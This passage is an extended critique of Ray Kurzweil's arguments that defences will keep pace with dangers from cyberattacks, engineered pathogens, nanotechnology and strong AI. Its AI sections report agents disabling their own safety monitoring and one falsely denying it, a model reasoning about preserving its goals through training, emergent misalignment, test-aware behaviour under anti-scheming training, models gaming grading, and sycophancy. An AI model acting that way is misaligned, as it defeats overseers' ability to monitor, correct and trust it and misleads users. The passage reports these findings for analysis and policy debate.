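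Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has since provided a test of this reply. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay (2023) compared American hospitals that suffered ransomware attacks with hospitals that did not. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Hospital computers surely save more lives than that, so Kurzweil's claim that the benefit exceeds the harm still holds. But he also wrote that the vast majority of virus writers would hold back if they thought people would die. Some attackers plainly do not hold back, and one such person with a pathogen may be enough to cause a disaster.

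The claim about regulation holds up less well. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Kurzweil measures the race by how quickly defenders invent a remedy, which misses this kind of failure. Light regulation also let companies sell insecure software and leave customers to pay for attacks. The European Union decided in 2024 to require makers of connected products to supply security updates.

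AI companies have lately tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (June 2026) judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but was less certain of its gain in finding them. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by that margin. Defenders therefore have roughly half a year, which is plenty of time for a company that updates its software every week but very little for a hospital with old machines.

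On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The remedy is for everyone to switch to newer American standards, which already exist and which the weaknesses do not affect. Both companies plan to do so by the middle of 2027.

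These episodes support Kurzweil's hope that defenders can get ahead, but they count against his explanation of how. He argued that software defenders won because knowledge of viruses was open to all, whereas in 2026 defenders gained time because two companies withheld dangerous knowledge. The discovery about cryptography is also relevant to his plans for nanotechnology, because the broadcast architecture depends on encrypted instructions.

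### Biodefence and COVID-19

Kurzweil admits that biology moves more slowly than software, and he blames regulation. He calls for antiviral drugs, faster approval of treatments, and random, confidential blood testing around the world for unknown pathogens. The drugs should work against many viruses, because there would be no time to develop a remedy for each, and he has high hopes for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. He told Congress that defence should receive tens of billions of dollars a year.

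Kurzweil was encouraged by the response to SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China to some thirty countries in 2003. He wrote that researchers sequenced its genome within 31 days, compared with fifteen years for HIV. The HIV figure is wrong, since scientists isolated that virus in 1983 and published its sequence in 1985. Isolating patients also did more than sequencing to end the SARS outbreak. People with SARS were most infectious when they were visibly ill, so hospitals could find them in time, and the disease killed fewer than 800 people. Kurzweil recognised that a virus that took longer to cause symptoms would be much harder to contain.

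COVID-19 came closer to that description, because people passed it on before they felt ill. Health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. Scientists published the genome on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had finalised a vaccine design. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. On 2 December Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, the first to complete large trials in a Western country. The United States authorised it nine days later. By then official counts had reached 1.5 million deaths. They have since passed seven million, and the World Health Organization estimated the full toll of 2020 and 2021 at about 15 million.

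Kurzweil was right that biologists would learn to design a defence very quickly, but less right about what would slow it down. American regulators took three weeks to review Pfizer's application for its Covid-19 vaccine. Most of the year was spent on trials, in which researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have saved months, and is the sort of risk he wanted the public to tolerate. The vaccines prevented millions of deaths, although they were the tailor-made remedies he had thought would come too late. The first drug based on RNA interference, approved in 2018, treats a rare inherited nerve disease.

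Faster approval can leave doubt about whether a drug works in people, as it has with the smallpox drug tecovirimat. Researchers cannot ethically give people smallpox, and since 2002 the United States has accepted evidence from animals in such cases, although Kurzweil described this change in 2005 as still under discussion. Regulators approved tecovirimat on this basis in 2018. When doctors later tested it on patients with mpox, a related disease, it did not heal their sores any faster than a placebo. It may still work against smallpox, but nobody can be sure before an outbreak.

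Kurzweil's claim that defences grow along with dangers depended on someone paying for them, and money has been scarcer than he hoped, even after the pandemic. In 2022 the White House asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic, close to the scale he had in mind, but Congress did not agree. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer had developed quickly against Covid.

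### Surveillance and the dates

Nobody has built the worldwide blood-testing programme, but researchers in Seattle discovered how useful and how difficult such testing could be. They had been collecting nasal swabs to study influenza. In late February 2020 they tested some for the new coronavirus without official approval and found that it was already spreading in the city. Officials told them to stop because the laboratory lacked the right certificate and the volunteers had not consented to that test. Kurzweil could fairly cite this as regulation hindering defence, though consent rules like this one make people willing to give samples.

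The rest of the surveillance Kurzweil proposed goes much further. He expected that by the 2020s people would have software running in their bodies and brains, and that governments would have "a legitimate need on occasion" to monitor it. He wanted courts and legislatures to supervise such powers. Joy conceded that people would resist the loss of privacy under his own system of inspections, but that system targeted research, whereas Kurzweil's could let police monitor the brains of people who had never worked in a laboratory. Relying on such powers somewhat weakens Kurzweil's argument that only a totalitarian state could enforce broad relinquishment.

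Those brain implants are one of several forecasts that have gone wrong. Kurzweil expected dust-sized devices to carry out reconnaissance before 2010. Hitachi had made a chip the size of a dust grain by 2007, but it could only transmit an identification number. He thought society would have to put defences against nanotechnology in place in the late 2010s, but there was no threat to defend against. He also expected nanobots that destroy viruses in the 2020s, but none existed by the end of 2026. In *Robots in your veins*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Rich reports that Kurzweil still thinks nanobots in the blood are only a few years away. David Honigmann, who reviewed the same book, wrote that it still lists gray goo as a threat and called Kurzweil "cautiously optimistic".

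Kurzweil's forecast that technology would protect the Earth from asteroids within one or two decades has held up well. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shifted its orbit. Astronomers have not yet found every dangerous asteroid, but asteroids, unlike human attackers, do not adapt to defences.

The slow development of nanotechnology has delayed both the danger of gray goo and the defence against it. But people can already make engineered viruses, and the nanobots that were supposed to protect against them by about now have not arrived. AI has advanced much faster than nanotechnology, so the dangers of AI, which come last in Kurzweil's sequence, may arrive before nanobots can defend against viruses, the first defence he expected.

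### Why defence might not keep up

Nick Bostrom later gave a general reason to doubt that defenders will always be able to counter new threats. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but they cannot un-invent a technology once they have it.

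No law of nature guarantees an affordable defence against a cheap weapon. In his main example, Bostrom supposes that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and a battery. Cities could not have survived for long, because a few people in any large population would have used the discovery.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, offer Kurzweil some support. They argue that as both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. For example, a program has a limited number of flaws, so defenders who search hard enough can find and fix most of those an attacker would find. This is the best argument for efforts like Project Glasswing. It applies poorly to pathogens, because nobody can repair the human body the way a programmer repairs code.

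Bostrom thinks a world with a black ball could protect itself only through policing effective enough to stop almost anyone from using the technology and, in some cases, through global government. Kurzweil would accept some of the policing, but he believes worldwide control would drive dangerous work underground. Kurzweil's programme could still succeed if no black ball turns up. Bostrom leaves open whether one will, but thinks the evidence gives nobody good reason to be confident that it won't.

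## Strong AI: the danger for which Kurzweil has no technical defense

Kurzweil's sequence of defences ends with strong AI. In the chapter's closing dialogue, his character describes its help against hostile nanobots as the good news. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker who gave the Luddites their name, adds, "Assuming it's on our side." The chapter ends with Kurzweil's character replying, "Indeed."

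Kurzweil deals with Ludd's worry in three short passages earlier in the chapter. Put together, they make this argument:

1. A greater intelligence will always find a way around measures that a lesser intelligence devises.
2. No purely technical strategy can therefore protect people from a hostile strong AI.
3. Strong AI will emerge in small steps from many projects. Each step must win acceptance in an open market, and people will build the results into their infrastructure, their bodies and their brains.
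4. Strong AI will therefore reflect human values, "because it will be us".
5. The best protection is to foster liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now.

Kurzweil admits that this plan is vague and calls it "certainly not foolproof". He expects machine intelligence to surpass biological intelligence eventually, and can only hope that human values will still have some influence then. He adds that people don't seem to agree on what those values should be.

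The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, thought the book was good but failed to deal adequately with AI. He was puzzled that Kurzweil described dangerous scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. The complaint is fair, since Kurzweil works out how many minutes gray goo would need to consume the living world but never describes what a hostile AI might do. Kurzweil also favours bans on particular dangerous designs in the other two fields but proposes none for strong AI.

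### Friendly AI

Kurzweil discusses only one technical approach, friendly AI, which is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to stay benevolent to humans even as it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute to work on the problem. Kurzweil knew the idea well, since he had published the introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) on his website. In the chapter he reports two of Yudkowsky's requirements. Because nobody can recall an AI that improves itself, its makers must "get it right the first time", and the initial design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors".

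The second requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because it allows errors that the makers can still correct. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) expected programmers to make mistakes and sought a design that would survive them. An AI has a reason to let its makers fix its goals if it regards them as a possibly faulty version of what the makers meant, but a reason to resist if it regards them as final. Yudkowsky also argued that an AI need not share human vices. People tend to abuse power because of how they evolved, and a designed mind has a different history.

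Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, and then act where those wishes agree. This at least addresses the lack of consensus that Kurzweil leaves unresolved, but there is still no known way to calculate those wishes.

Kurzweil calls these proposals useful for discussion but says that no strategy available in 2005 could "absolutely ensure" that AI would hold human values. He is right, but his own strategy offers even less assurance, so this is a weak reason to prefer it. He accepted several imperfect layers of protection for nanotechnology and could have done the same for AI.

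### Would a greater intelligence want to get around its own values?

Kurzweil's first premise holds for many barriers. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. But "always" is too strong, because intelligence has limits, just as even a perfect chess player cannot force a win from a lost position.

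The premise is also a problem for Kurzweil's own remedy, which is to foster good values. If instilled values count as a measure devised by a lesser intelligence, a greater one will get around them too, and the remedy will fail. If they don't count, because a mind has no reason to get around its own values, then engineers could protect people by giving an AI the right values, and the second premise is false. Kurzweil might answer that the strategy is not "purely" technical because the values come from society, but putting them into the machine is still an engineering task.

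Hibbard made much the same point in his review. He wanted engineers to design AI that would "not want to circumvent protective measures", and governments to regulate AI as they regulate other dangerous technologies. He expected some people to break the rules, so he also proposed building law-abiding AIs to help find and eliminate the others. He remarked that Kurzweil prescribes the same approach for viruses and nanobots.

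Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. A benevolent AI would protect its benevolence for the same reason, but an AI with bad goals would protect those too. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research found that a Chinese model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve goals nobody wanted.

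Everything then depends on whether engineers can put the right values in from the start. Hibbard's early work shows how this can go wrong. In 2001 he proposed rewarding an AI for making people happy, using smiles as part of the evidence that they were happy. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that his newer design used people's expressions of agreement to correct how the AI recognized happiness.

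### The evidence on instilling values

Kurzweil expected strong AI to draw heavily on reverse engineering of the brain. Today's language models learn mainly from an enormous body of human writing. He claimed that AI will reflect its society, and this training provides a mechanism for that which he did not foresee. Unfortunately, the writing also contains human vices.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a class. Training therefore shapes something like general character, but developers can shape it badly without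 meaning to.

Anthropic tries to do this on purpose by training its model Claude on a written constitution. According to the company's head, Dario Amodei, the constitution encourages the model to think of itself as an ethical and balanced person. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Amodei compares the document to a letter from a dead parent "sealed until adulthood". This is close to what Kurzweil hoped for, except that one company chooses the values. In the same article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asks "aligned to whose values?" and says he gets nervous when people think they can keep training because their model is "a nice guy".

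Some of this training works, at least in tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception. The rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, which accounted for part of the improvement. Models noticing tests has since become more common. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A good score from such a model is weak evidence about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

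AI can also help with the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and flattering users. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence against the claim that no technical strategy can work, and it supports Hibbard's hope that AI can help control AI. But researchers could already measure these failures. The hostile strong AI that Kurzweil feared would be much more capable than these models, and its worst failure might be one that nobody had measured.

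Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is much less hopeful. Forbes Australia (November 2026) reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. The smiley faces were an extreme version of the same problem. Introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in September 2025, Luisa Rodriguez wrote that nobody knows how to specify the values of future AI.

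Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern deep learning, has become more optimistic. He told Goldman (2026) that his new research had changed his outlook "by a big margin". He wants to build an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. If this works, Kurzweil's first premise won't apply to it, because the system will have no goal that escaping would serve. We don't yet know whether such a system could compete with AI agents, which companies want because they act.

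Kurzweil's second premise looks too pessimistic, given the evidence that technical work changes how models behave, but his caution about certainty has held up better.

### What the market selects

Kurzweil expects an open market to favour AI that embodies widely shared values, because customers can reject each step they dislike. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Trials with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

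Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The market had helped to cause the problem, because the ratings measured what pleased people in the moment, though Kurzweil could count the withdrawal as the market working. People will also pay for a machine that pleases them, whether or not it is good for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users missed its warmth that the company restored it for paying customers.

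Customers can see flattery, but they cannot easily see whether a model would deceive its makers, and a dangerous model could also harm people who never bought it. Companies also use their strongest models internally before selling them, so customers cannot reject those models while the models are helping to build the next ones. Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, which suggests that the two can conflict.

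In the chapter, Kurzweil compares the open market only with "secretive government programs" and repeats his warning about underground work. Hibbard replied that nobody would have preferred an open market in nuclear weapons. He also pointed out that Kurzweil had just joined Joy in opposing publication of the 1918 influenza genome. Unlike a bomb, AI has many peaceful uses, which is a good reason not to hide all of it in a government laboratory. But Hibbard wanted rules that democracies agree on openly, an option that Kurzweil's comparison leaves out.

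### The merger comes too late

Kurzweil's claim that AI "will be us" is partly a matter of definition, because he counts any machine intelligence that derives from human civilisation as human. By that definition, a machine that killed everyone would also be human, so calling AI human doesn't make it safe. He also has to claim that people will physically merge with strong AI and guide it from within.

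On Kurzweil's current forecast, strong AI will exist for years before most people could merge with it. In 2005 he expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2029, when the brain implants he forecast for the 2020s would already be in use. According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he has kept the 2029 date. But in a lecture described in MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he put brain nanobots in the 2030s and the full merger in 2045.

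Even that forecast looks early for the interfaces. Elon Musk's company Neuralink surgically places implants in the brain that are meant to let paralysed people control computers. It has worked with just over thirty participants. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators approved the company's first pivotal trial in November 2026. A pivotal trial is a large trial that can support a request to sell a device.

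In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, which wants to send particles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company is experimenting on mice and is years from a product. Subsense (2026) calls its work preclinical in its announcement.

Merging with AI would not settle whether its values can be trusted, even if the merger came in time. Kurzweil told his MIT audience that merging would expand human intelligence a millionfold. The machine part would then do nearly all the thinking, so a person would need to trust its values as much as those of a separate machine. The philosopher Susan Schneider, also quoted in Fortune, warns that after enough enhancement the person who remains "may not even be you".

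Hibbard responded to the claim that AI will be us by asking, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to come first, and he foresaw that without regulation, gaps in intelligence between people would be wider than the gap between people and their pets. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil argues that such technologies quickly become almost free. That may be true, but the first people to gain vastly greater intelligence might act on their advantage before everyone else catches up.

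### What Kurzweil says now

Kurzweil now gives technical work a larger role and describes the dangers of AI more specifically than he did in the 2005 chapter. In 2017 he attended a conference at Asilomar that produced principles for safe AI and was modelled on the biologists' meeting of 1975. According to a review for the Cato Institute, the chapter on peril in *The Singularity Is Nearer* distinguishes three dangers. People may misuse an AI that works as intended. Its makers may give it instructions that don't match what they want, which researchers call outer misalignment. Or it may learn harmful ways of reaching its goal, which they call inner misalignment.

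In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from the book, Kurzweil (2024) says people should focus on making AI safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing. He accepts that people will not be able to fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them. He considers "eliciting latent knowledge" a promising line of research. It aims to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. Christiano's research group set out this problem in 2021.

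Kurzweil still makes the old argument in his 2024 essay, but in a weaker form. In 2005 he wrote that he believed the open market was the best environment for good values. He now calls market acceptance "one hopeful argument", though he repeats that AI will in an important sense "be" us. His strategy now includes technical alignment, but he still says the most important way to keep AI safe is to improve human governance and institutions.

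His tone about control has changed more. In 2005 he wrote, "Intelligence is inherently impossible to control." In 2024 he wrote that people are not doomed to fail in controlling these perils, and he said the same in the 2025 lecture. His evidence is that humanity has avoided nuclear war. This shows that people can restrain themselves from using a terrible weapon, which is relevant to misuse but has little bearing on a machine with aims of its own. On the podcast that TWiT summarises, he said that AI is "not an alien invasion" because people are creating it, and that they must train it to mirror human reasoning.

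He also trusts the companies. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that all the major ones put more effort into safety and alignment than into new advances, but its reporter doesn't believe him. The reporter is almost certainly right. OpenAI's best-known promise, made in 2023, was to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. Even a company that kept such a promise would have most of its computing power for other work. The Cato reviewer shares Kurzweil's preference for letting innovators proceed without permission, but worried that Kurzweil's view might be naive.

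### Slowing AI without a totalitarian state

A narrow ban on some kinds of AI research would fit Kurzweil's general position, and he had an opportunity to support one in March 2023. An open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

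In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he did not sign. He found "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical, and he thought that those who paused might fall far behind those who didn't. He wanted to address the safety concerns in "a more tailored way" that would keep the benefits for medicine, education and energy. The European Union's AI Act has since adopted a less vague criterion, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold needs regular revision, because developers learn to do more with less computing.

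The worry about falling behind was better founded. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". The episode shows that companies will not stop when asked, but not what they would do if a law required them to stop.

By 2026 some of the companies were asking for such a law. In July more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei (2026), who opposes a general pause, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before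 using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Others would go further. Kokotajlo described his "Plan A" to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development to allow time to solve alignment. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Reason (November 2026) objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is close to fine-grained relinquishment.

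None of these proposals is law, so nobody has tested them. But Amodei's plan is not totalitarian. It would apply to a few companies with enormous data centres, and democracies already send inspectors into nuclear plants and make drug companies wait for approval. Kurzweil may be right that only a worldwide dictatorship could stop progress in GNR altogether, but governments could slow the most dangerous part of AI research with ordinary regulation.

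David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a different objection, calling the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Established companies can afford evaluators and delays more easily than new ones. His objection is a reason to write the rules carefully and to keep the companies from writing them, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary.

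Foreign competition is a harder problem. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) put the best Chinese model that anyone can download about three months behind the best closed models on sale. A 90-day wait could use up most of that lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. China has much less computing power than the United States, which might slow its developers if they tried to pull ahead, but a long slowdown would still need an agreement between the two countries. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November 2026, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

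Kurzweil's warning applies more the longer a restriction lasts. Training a leading model now takes so much hardware and electricity that inspectors could find the sites. As computing gets cheaper and methods improve, smaller groups will be able to do the same work with equipment that is easier to hide. A delay of a few years would require supervising large data centres, but a permanent ban on superintelligence might eventually require governments to watch ordinary computers.
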